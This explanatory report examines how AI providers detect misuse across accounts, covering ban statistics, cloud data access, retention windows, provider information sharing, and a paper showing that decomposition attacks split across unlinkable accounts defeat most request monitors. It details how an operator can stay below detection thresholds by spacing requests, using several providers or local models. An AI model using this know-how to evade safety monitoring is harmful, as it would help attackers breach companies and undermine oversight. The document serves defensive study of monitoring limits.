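In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and appeals were about three times as likely to succeed. The totals don't show whether the company made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, became more lenient on appeals, or reversed one large batch of mistaken bans.

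Reviewers reversed 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%, but the share that were wrong could be higher because roughly 96% of the bans were never appealed. If those bans were wrong as often as the ones people appealed against, about 1.2 million customers would have lost their accounts unfairly. That estimate is probably much too high, because someone with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal. The reviewers may also have upheld some wrong bans and reversed some correct ones.

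Bulk registration can also make the error rate look lower than it is for ordinary customers. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to resellers and other bulk operators who never appealed. The 42,000 reversals would then be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million bans. That figure would still only be the share of bans that Anthropic reversed. To calculate a false positive rate, we would also need to know how many honest customers it has.

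The counts are even less informative about bans for cyberattacks. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, and it also bans accounts for other violations, such as registering from an unsupported country. Its study of malicious cyber activity covered 832 accounts banned over a year, less than 0.01% of the bans in the first half of 2026 alone. If all 832 bans had been mistakes, the totals would be almost the same.

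A provider could estimate its error rate much more accurately by asking investigators who hadn't worked on the cases to review a random sample of the linked accounts it had banned, including those whose owners never appealed. If they found 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the error rate would be about 2%, although they could still miss an innocent customer whose records looked just like an attacker's.

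## What a single provider cannot see

Investigators can search only the records their own company holds. Some of the freight attacker's requests may have gone to another company, some may have been in records that have since expired, and some may never have reached any provider.

### Models sold through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy access to a model from a cloud company instead of from its developer. Unlike the unauthorised resellers, the cloud companies have the developer's permission. Amazon sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through a service called Bedrock, and Microsoft does the same through Foundry.

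On Amazon Bedrock, a model's developer has no access to customers' prompts, because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs each model in accounts that the developer can't enter. AWS's *Data retention* says that customers who want Claude Fable 5 or its updates must let AWS keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to these models, but AWS does the reviewing and doesn't pass the text on. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores no text for review, whatever setting the customer chooses. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email customers to ask about suspected abuse, and may suspend those who break the rules or don't answer.

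The terms were different when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to agree to a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now calls this setting "legacy" and says it shares no content with developers. Going by these terms, Anthropic could once compare Fable conversations on Bedrock with those on its own service, but now it has to rely on AWS to find anything suspicious on Bedrock.

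OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud are offered under a similar arrangement. Microsoft doesn't make the prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft uses its own systems to detect recurring signs of abuse, lets authorised employees read flagged conversations, and can slow down or suspend an account. Some customers have approval to opt out of storage and human review, which leaves only automated checks of the text as it passes through.

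Claude on Foundry is an exception. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the service itself, even when it runs on Microsoft's hardware. Anthropic keeps classifier scores, identifiers and the conversations its safety systems flag, but the customer pays through Microsoft. An analyst at Anthropic could therefore find the freight company's name in a flagged conversation but might have to ask Microsoft who held the account.

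| How the customer gets the model | Who holds any stored prompts | Who knows the customer | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Mainly Microsoft | Microsoft, and presumably Anthropic |
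| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Presumably Google | Presumably Google |

An operator with one account at Anthropic and another at AWS could use the same model for both halves of a campaign, and neither company would have records of both. AWS could still share statistics with Anthropic without sharing any text. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said AWS might share classifier metrics with developers. Such metrics could reveal misuse of the model through a rise in blocked requests, but they wouldn't include the domain or filename an investigator needs to link two accounts.

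A cloud platform may also see activity that no single developer can. AWS keeps flagged traffic from most of the OpenAI models it sells for up to 30 days, along with all traffic from Fable 5 and 5.1, except for some customers with a zero-retention arrangement. If one customer used both OpenAI and Fable models for a campaign, AWS could in principle link the activity. AWS doesn't say whether it does this.

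### How long the record lasts

Under zero data retention, which many regulated businesses insist on, a provider processes a request and then discards the text. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company then deletes the text automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Flagged text can stay for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Businesses could still use Anthropic's other models without retention.

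OpenAI kept zero retention for eligible business customers, with a legal exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. But it acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of what such systems miss. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one ask about remote access or which security tools can detect it.

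Thirty days is enough for some patterns. Anthropic mentions a type of jailbreak that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, which an attacker can do in an afternoon. A patient operator is harder to catch. If someone sends one request every d days and the provider keeps text for R days, the most requests the record can hold at once is:

R / d + 1, rounded down

Suppose the freight attacker sends the six requests 12 days apart. With R = 30, the provider never has more than three of them at once. If Magnet worked from the retained text alone, it would never find more than three of the five capabilities on its list, one short of its threshold. The provider would need to keep text for 60 days to have all six requests at once. Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because the freight company may fix the flaw or change a stolen password in the meantime.

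The provider could keep Magnet's short string of zeros and ones after deleting the conversations, which would solve this problem. But it couldn't use the string to answer new questions. If a security company published the attacker's domain two months later, the provider couldn't search the deleted conversations for it. If an investigator discovered a campaign as long as the nine-month one against Vietnamese organisations on its last day, and the provider kept only 30 days of text, about a ninth of the campaign would be available. The operator's own records aren't subject to that limit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

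Keeping more text reduces privacy, and nearly all of the people affected have done nothing wrong. Prompts can contain privileged legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports of drug side effects, and rules often limit who may read them. A bank that lets an AI company store such material may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Doubling the retention period roughly doubles the text that a thief could steal or a court could demand at any given time. Anthropic limits access to a small group of reviewers and records each time they read something, which reduces the risk of misuse by staff but doesn't reduce how much is stored. The benefit of keeping more text is also hard to measure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued that it needed to keep data for a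 meaningful period, but not that this period had to be 30 days.

### Monitoring data that the customer holds

Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, began a public beta in November 2026. Businesses still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally scans this data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds something, the customer receives an alert with details. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

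In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check this claim until OpenAI published its technical paper, planned for September. In both systems, software still has to read the text, so the privacy protection depends on what that software can pass on.

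This arrangement should work well when someone steals a bank's API key, because the bank's security staff can quickly say whether a network scan was theirs, while an analyst at Anthropic would have to ask. The arrangement may work less well if the thief spreads the campaign over keys from ten companies, because each company then holds a tenth of the evidence under its own encryption. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the design allows monitoring across time and accounts, but doesn't explain how it would compare one customer's conversations with another's. Ten alerts in one week might make an analyst suspicious, but the analyst would need matching details, such as a shared target, to show that the same thief caused them.

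### Other companies' models and local ones

The attacker can also do part of the work outside the provider's service. OpenAI's October 2025 report says the company was increasingly disrupting operators who seemed to use several AI models. "Stop News", the Russian influence operation, had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. The phishing cluster had looked into DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the cluster went on to automate anything or which model it used.

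OpenAI's February 2026 report says more generally that operators may use different models at different points in their work. Its main example is the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT had refused to help plan. OpenAI learned only later that the campaign had probably gone ahead, because the same user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. If the user had edited those reports with a local model, OpenAI might have recorded only one refused request.

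These findings show that operators combine models, but not how often. A provider usually learns about another model only when a user mentions it or asks for something to use with it, so careful operators are probably missing from the evidence. The clearest examples come from influence operations. Intruders have similar reasons to combine models, such as finding one that will answer a request another refused, but there is less published evidence that they do.

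A model that runs on the operator's own hardware leaves no record with any provider. Investigators may find traces if the operator pastes the model's output into a hosted model, or if the victim recovers a script from a hacked computer. Otherwise, they may never learn which model did that part of the work, or whether a person did it without a model.

### What companies can tell each other

A domain or file hash is the easiest thing for providers to share. It usually belongs to the attacker and reveals little about other people, and another provider can search for it immediately. OpenAI shared indicators with industry partners after banning the Russian-speaking malware developer described in its October report. An email address, phone number or payment card could be better evidence, because an operator may register with the same one at several companies. But it identifies a person, and that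 person may be the victim of a stolen account. Descriptions of methods are safer to publish but harder to match automatically with activity on another service.

An operator can read public threat reports and replace whatever they expose. Sharing information privately avoids this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report says that the company also shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Notifying victims can help an investigation too. The freight company has its own server logs and knows whether it hired anyone to test its systems, and no AI provider can look up either.

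Privacy law makes account details harder to share than domains. In the European Union, email and IP addresses generally count as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to share them, which protecting a network can provide. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share indicators, but they have to remove personal details that aren't directly related to the threat. The law lapsed for several weeks in 2025 before Congress revived it, so companies can't assume its protection will last.

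That law also offers some protection from competition claims. Competing companies can usually warn each other about a malicious domain, but an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like a boycott. Each company therefore has good reason to investigate and decide for itself. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts may also reveal a company's customers to a rival.

Competition affects how much each company records. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August 2026, Anthropic warned that its 30-day rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI previewed its zero-retention alternative the week after that report.

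Outside information has led AI providers to act, as in Anthropic's case of the North Korean IT workers. But there doesn't seem to be a published case in which one AI provider's findings about its own users led another to close accounts. The closest is the "A2Z" case, in which Anthropic's report let OpenAI link two influence operations. OpenAI thanked Anthropic for the report but didn't describe any new bans resulting from it.

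Private sharing may work even though no case has been published. Anthropic gave indicators from GTG-1002 to other leading AI developers, and any of them could have closed accounts without announcing it.

### One domain shared between two providers

Suppose the freight attacker uses two providers and a local model. Provider A gets the website summary and the notice to staff, which links to a page on `freight-portal.example`. Provider B gets the database export and the nightly upload, which sends the files to the same domain. The local model checks the web application for known flaws and writes the script that lists administrators.

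Provider B investigates first. The freight company confirms that it didn't authorise the export, and Provider B sends Provider A the domain and warns that someone is using it to steal data. Provider A searches its records, finds the notice and replies that it has a match.

| Who | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | A website summary and a routine notice about passwords | The notice is probably phishing, and the account may belong to a data thief |
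| Provider B | A database export and an upload that the freight company didn't authorise | The same operator probably has an account with Provider A |
| Anyone with access to the local model's computer | The flaw check and the list of administrators | No change |
| The freight company | An unauthorised export | A warning that staff may have received phishing messages, if a provider passes it on |

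The match is strong evidence if the domain is private, but Provider A still has to rule out a security researcher asking about it. Between them, the two providers now know about four of the six steps. In terms of Magnet's list, Provider A has 11000 and Provider B has 00011. Together these make 11011, four of the five capabilities, which would be enough to flag a single user. But to combine the strings, the providers would also have to tell each other what each account had produced, which reveals more about a customer than a domain name does.

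The search finds nothing if the attacker wrote the notice 40 days earlier and Provider A keeps text for only 30 days. It also finds nothing if the attacker used Provider A's model through a cloud platform that doesn't share prompts with Provider A. Provider B would then need to send the domain to that platform, but may have no way of knowing which platform the attacker used.

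## What linkage can achieve when accounts cannot be connected

The domain in the last example helped because the attacker had used it with both providers. If the attacker's accounts have no domain, payment card, instruction file or other detail in common, a provider has little evidence beyond the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026, examines how well any defence can work in that situation. Its first author, Bowen Sun, also led the work on TwinGate. The paper finds that a provider can stop few of these attacks without blocking many harmless requests, unless it has other evidence or can make new identities and repeated attempts costly.

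### Who sends the requests and who collects the answers

A visible group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account or follow the same network route. An answer-pooling party, which the paper calls an access coalition, is anyone who can put all the answers they receive in one place.

Visible groups often don't match the parties that pool answers. The freight company's attacker is one such party but may appear as three visible groups, while dozens of these parties can share a reseller's account, which is a single visible group.

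An attack succeeds when one party has received every answer the task needs. The provider can count what each visible group has received, as Magnet does, but it can't see the operator combine the answers, because that happens on the operator's own computer.

### Two logs that look the same

Suppose a provider's log contains these three requests, and a data theft needs all three answers.

| Time | Account | Request |
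|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A | Export a database's tables |
| 11:45 | B | List the users with administrator rights |
| 15:20 | C | Upload a folder every night |

The log could come from one operator who combines the answers or from three engineers who have never met. The wording, times and account details are the same in both cases, so any detector that works only from the log must treat both cases the same way. If it allows all three requests, the operator gets everything needed for the theft. If it blocks one, it stops the operator in the first case but wrongly blocks an engineer in the second.

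More analysis of the same log can't remove this ambiguity. The provider could calculate embeddings, summarise the requests, or inspect the model's draft answers, but the results would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the log.

A log can still indicate how likely it is that a single operator is behind the requests. If past investigations showed that nine out of ten such logs came from a single operator, the provider would have good reason to block. The paper's ideal defender can use any pattern of this kind. To calculate what must be given up for protection, the paper then makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker's request for each step looks the same as harmless users' requests for that step.

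### The cost of stopping a single attempt

Suppose ten harmless people ask for the same step as the attacker. The provider sees 11 requests, and each is equally likely to be the attacker's. If it blocks one at random, it has a 1 in 11 chance of stopping the attacker, so on average it blocks ten harmless requests for every attack request it stops.

An attacker who lacks one step can't finish the task, so the provider should concentrate on the step that the fewest harmless users need. The best possible defence then leaves:

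attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

B is the number of matched benign requests that the provider expects to block during one campaign. To calculate D, we find the needed step with the fewest matched benign requests in each task, then add those counts across all tasks. Attack success here means the attacker's highest success rate on any single task.

For example, if the rarest steps of three tasks have 10, 20 and 30 matched benign requests, D is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. If the provider accepts blocking six harmless requests on average, attack success is 1 − 6/60, or 90%.

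| Harmless requests blocked on average (B) | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 90% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 0% |

The provider can hold the attacker's success rate to 90% with one random draw per campaign. With 10% probability, it blocks every request for the three chosen steps, including all 60 harmless ones, and otherwise it blocks nothing. A separate draw for each step would also stop each step 10% of the time, but the attacker would complete at least one of the three in 99.9% of campaigns instead of 90%.

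A provider that cared only about the average task could instead use all six wrongful blocks on the first task and stop it 60% of the time. That would lower the average success rate to 80% but leave the other two tasks unprotected.

The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes the requests, their order and the accounts in advance, and tries each step once.
- The listed steps are the only way to complete each task.
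- Each step has at least one matched benign request, and no request counts towards more than one step or task.
- Given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that step.
- The provider recognises exactly which step each request supplies, and ordinary traffic supplies none of them.
- The provider knows which step in each task has the fewest matched benign requests, or at least their relative numbers, and can make one random decision for the whole campaign.

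The last two assumptions favour the provider, so a real detector would usually do worse than the formula predicts. The fourth assumption favours the attacker, and most of the work of linking accounts is trying to make it false.

### Why grouping decides the cost

The researchers applied the theorem to 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests. They compared two extreme ways harmless users might appear to the service.

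In the harder case, every harmless job and every attack request comes from an account the provider has never seen, so the provider cannot use the account to tell who is sending a request. D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.54%. If the provider can block at most 1% of harmless requests, or about 114, attack success would still be about 94.3%.

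In the easier case, all the harmless requests for a step come from one account that keeps returning, while the attacker uses new accounts. The provider chooses one step in each task and blocks the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. It therefore blocks one request from the harmless account before recognising that account. Over 91 tasks, this causes 91 wrongful blocks, or about 0.80%.

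| How harmless users appear | Wrongful blocks needed to stop every attack | Share of matched benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always through new accounts | 1,998 | 17.54% |
| Through one familiar account per step | 91 | 0.80% |

Both rows involve the same requests, which the provider recognises perfectly. The cost is 22 times as high in the first row only because the attacker looks like everyone else who asks for that step.

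A real service is probably somewhere in between. An IT support firm may export databases through the same key every week, but a freelancer may open an account for one job. A rule against unfamiliar accounts would repeatedly block people like the freelancer, and the low average would not show this. The researchers also tried the rule on randomly generated groupings with a 1% limit on wrongful blocks. Median attack success was 80.24%, and 90% of the groupings fell between about 36% and 91%.

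The assumption that no two tasks share a step makes defence look somewhat harder than it might be. If several attacks need the same step, blocking it disrupts them all. When the researchers merged steps so that 80% were shared, the 17.54% figure fell to 13.41%, which is still far above what most providers would accept.

### What happens after repeated attempts

The easier case stays easy only if the attacker gets one attempt at each step. With a 1% limit on blocked matched benign requests, the ideal defence stops every attack on the first attempt. Attack success returns to 37.09% after two attempts and reaches 92.10% after 16. The general result is:

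attack success after R attempts = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

β is the share of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every attack if each step allowed only one attempt. In the easier case, d is about 0.80%. With two attempts and a 1% limit, the fraction is 0.01 / (0.0080 × 1.99), or about 0.63, which leaves the attacker with about 37%.

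Harmless users also try again after being wrongly blocked. To withhold a step completely, the provider must refuse every repeat, including theirs, and each of those refusals uses up more of its 1% allowance.

This result depends heavily on how the provider counts wrongful blocks. Under the 1% limit, an engineer who tries five times and never gets an answer counts as five wrongful blocks. The provider could instead count the share of harmless jobs that never get an answer, so the engineer would count once. The researchers show that the number of attempts then drops out of the formula. A 1% limit on that measure would allow the 0.80% needed in the easier case, so an ideal defender could still stop every attack. In the harder case, attack success would stay at about 94.3%.

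The provider also can't tell from a refusal alone whether it stopped an attacker or an engineer, so it needs another source of information, such as a check with the customer, to improve its rule.

### Testing real detectors

The researchers started with 491 invented programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and kept those that met the three conditions for a decomposition attack. Two commercial models had to refuse the whole task. A local model with its refusals removed had to fail to complete it alone. When the local model then split the task into requests for a commercial service, the combined answers had to pass automated tests.

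This left 262 tasks. The main data set includes the 91 that have at least ten matched benign requests for every step, with 365 steps in total. Language models created the benign requests by rewriting the attack requests for harmless settings. The researchers kept a rewrite only if the answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the original.

They then assigned one request for each step to the attacker and the rest to harmless users, and repeated this with different assignments, so a detector could not succeed just by learning the wording of the original attack. To count as usable, a detector had to block no more than 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary requests. At settings that met only the first limit, the adapted TwinGate blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary requests.

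The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks. The table shows six of the detectors, each with one attempt per step.

| Detector | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Adapted online monitor | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on words and letter sequences | 94.61% | 1.32% | No |
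| Language model with a list of protected tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | No |
| Matching requests to a list of known steps | 93.88% | 1.42% | No |

The best practical detector within the limits therefore stopped only 2.36% of attacks. A second test used 11 families of related tasks that were not used in training or calibration. Detectors that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of these attacks succeed. The monitor with the running summary stopped most of them, but it also blocked 64.73% of matched benign requests. Even when the researchers chose new thresholds using the test tasks themselves, the lowest attack success rate within a 1% limit was 96.29%.

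The researchers also checked that their test could be used to identify a good defence. In one setting, the detector that matches requests to known steps stopped every attack on the first attempt, but after a second attempt the average attack success rate was 98.88%.

These percentages are weak evidence about the best monitor a provider could build. The language models acting as judges had only two billion parameters and read at most 400 characters of each request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 matched benign requests in the main test, those 400 characters ended before the question. The adapted TwinGate also read too little, covering less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed this, its encoder distinguished requests for attack steps from ordinary traffic moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78, but TwinGate still had no setting that stopped attacks within both limits.

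### Why perfect recognition did not help

The researchers also tested a detector that was given the exact step each request supplied. No provider has such a detector, but the test shows what would remain difficult if providers could identify those steps from the requests themselves.

| What the detector knows | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
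| The exact step, with a separate record for each visible group | 100% | 0% |
| The exact step and who collects the answers | 0% | 0% |

If the detector keeps one record for everybody, it adds a school's list of administrators to a photographer's nightly upload and a shop's database export, and treats them as one theft. If it keeps a separate record for each visible group, it misses an attacker who uses a new group for each step. The last row is a reference point that uses information hidden from real services. It combines only the answers that someone is really combining, so it stops every attack and blocks nobody wrongly.

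A better classifier can therefore identify what an answer contains more accurately, but not where the answer goes. The practical detectors had the same difficulty. The monitor with the running summary blocked attack requests 1.015 times as often as matched benign ones. The uncertainty range included 1, so within the limits there was no clear evidence that the monitor could distinguish the two.

The 22.34% would be a much smaller share of a whole service's traffic. In one of the paper's simulations, only 0.061% of harmless requests asked for a step that an attack needed. The detector with a single record blocked 25.49% of such requests on the second set of tasks. At those rates, it would block about 0.0155% of all harmless requests, or about 1,550 a day on a service with ten million daily requests.

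A provider might accept that number if the attacks were dangerous enough. The researchers warn that such an average understates the detector's burden, which would fall entirely on the same kinds of customers. The estimate also assumes perfect recognition, and ordinary IT work is probably a much larger share of requests than these specialised tasks.

### How closely this resembles real campaigns

The tasks are small programming jobs that the researchers ran in an isolated environment. A real intrusion has a target, takes days or months, and gives the operator many chances to repeat a filename or reveal a server. The paper's definition also leaves out campaigns with a step that the service would refuse even if it saw only that step. GTG-2002, for example, asked for ransom notes, which few harmless users need.

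The benign traffic is also constructed. Public data doesn't show how many honest users need the same steps as an attacker, or how often those users return through the same account, so the researchers tried several possibilities. On the second set of tasks, with one matched benign request per attack request, attack success against the monitor with the running summary was 39.77% on the first attempt and 84.16% by the fifth. With about 11.6 matched benign requests per attack request, no detector within the limits reduced attack success below 99.43%.

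In the theory, doubling every kind of harmless request doubles the number of people a defence affects but leaves the percentages unchanged. A provider gains more when each attack has at least one step that very few harmless users need. A database export would be a poor step to look for, but a request for code that works only against one company's system might be a good one.

Another researcher reached a similar limit using real conversations. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied groups of accounts that copy a model's abilities, with no payment or network details to connect them. A monitor can catch such a group only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. If harmless users behave exactly like the campaign with probability π in a given week, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most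 a share α of weeks, then:

chance of detection ≤ α / π

With a false alarm limit of 1% and harmless lookalikes in half of all weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign at most 2% of the time.

In experiments, Khilar's main detectors caught 86% to 100% of campaigns in which 50 accounts sent questions from a mathematics data set. But one detector that caught 86% also raised false alarms in 87% to 88% of cases in which a harmless customer ran a mathematics test from a few accounts. The campaign's accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts compared, and Khilar found no usable detector when they made up 2.5% or less. A campaign with six requests would give such a monitor far less data than one that sends thousands.

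The paper's least realistic assumption is probably that accounts cannot be linked at all. Operators can get accounts in bulk. Anthropic describes one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced banned ones, but Anthropic could still identify the accounts as one network. Hackers have likewise reused servers, code and instruction files.

A few reliable links can make a text-based detector much more useful. When Khilar gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found enough of the others to bring the total to 96–100%. This is a best case, because the detector was also given the number of accounts, and its thresholds were chosen using the correct answers. The result still suggests that a provider should use similarity between requests to extend a link it already has, and be more cautious about using similarity alone to create one.

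### Blocking in advance and acting later

All the paper's defences have to decide before the service answers, partly because a service can't take back an answer the attacker has already received. The defences can therefore use only the information available at that moment.

Investigators can wait for outside evidence, such as a statement from the freight company that it hired nobody, or malware that contains the script and contacts a server mentioned by another account. This evidence is not in the original log, so the argument about identical logs no longer applies.

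Some real operators leave enough evidence to act on, as in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report, which covers seven kinds of harm. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse through human investigations and automated safeguards.

Whether late action is good enough depends on the harm. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email in message 14 of a conversation, decides to send it in message 25, and emails the stolen data to the attacker in message 68. An alarm at message 40 could still prevent the theft, but one at message 71 could help only later victims.

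We can compare the two approaches using two invented operators. One wants to break into 20 companies, one a week, and the other wants only the freight company's database. In this example, advance blocking stops 5.7% of break-ins, the rate the ideal defence achieved in the harder case with a 1% limit. Investigators take six weeks to find the operator, and a ban then keeps the operator out.

| | Break-ins prevented, out of 20 | Break-ins prevented, out of 1 |
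|---|---|---|
| Blocking in advance | 1.1 on average | 0.06 on average |
| Ban after six weeks | 14 | 0 |

Acting later works much better than advance blocking against the first operator, but it is useless against the second. Its advantage would shrink if the first operator could cheaply buy new accounts and carry on.

Investigation and automatic blocking can also work together. Once investigators have confirmed the attacker's private server, the provider can automatically block requests that tell software to contact it. Very few harmless users would make such a request, so the formula's number of matched benign requests is very small for this step, and the block could stay well within a 1% limit.

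### What can change the result

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists several ways to get around its bound. Some add information about who is pooling answers, some limit new identities or attempts, and some make the answers less useful.

| Measure | Why the bound no longer applies in the same way | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable links through payment, identity checks or private servers | Visible groups come closer to answer-pooling parties | Stolen accounts and shared cards can create false links |
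| Reports from victims or malware samples | They can distinguish cases that produce the same log | They may arrive after the harm |
| A limit on identities per person | The operator can't use a new identity for every step | Several people can work together |
| A limit on requests per person | The operator gets fewer attempts | Honest users with a lot of work reach the limit too |
| Permission tied to a named target | An agent can act only where the customer has authority | The operator may run a script outside the service |

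Limiting how many identities a customer can have need not reveal everything the customer does. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system in which an issuer checks who a person is and then allows them at most k identities. The system uses blind signatures, which let the issuer approve a token without seeing its contents.

If k is two and the freight attacker works alone, the attacker has to split the five capabilities on Magnet's list between two identities, so one identity must have at least three. Lowering Magnet's threshold to three would then catch the attacker but cause more false alarms. The limit of k identities per person depends on honest issuers. An issuer that approved people without checking them could let one person have more than k identities until websites stopped accepting its tokens.

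*STAR* (2026) limits requests instead of linking them. It is designed to keep a registered user's requests unlinkable, so the provider doesn't learn which ones belong together, while ensuring that N malicious users can't make more than K × N successful authentications in a given period. If K is 50 a day and an operator has registered three users, the operator gets at most 150 a day. This limit can restrict repeated attempts, but it would hardly matter for a campaign that needs only six answers.

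A provider can also create new evidence by intervening. Khilar suggests slowing a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of harmless teams that had set up backup accounts. The test took 12 weeks, so it would suit a long copying operation better than a break-in that might be over in a day.

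Restrictions on what an agent may do can work without linking any accounts. If the provider lets its agent scan only networks whose owners have confirmed that the customer may scan them, the freight attacker can't use that agent to scan the company from any of the three accounts.
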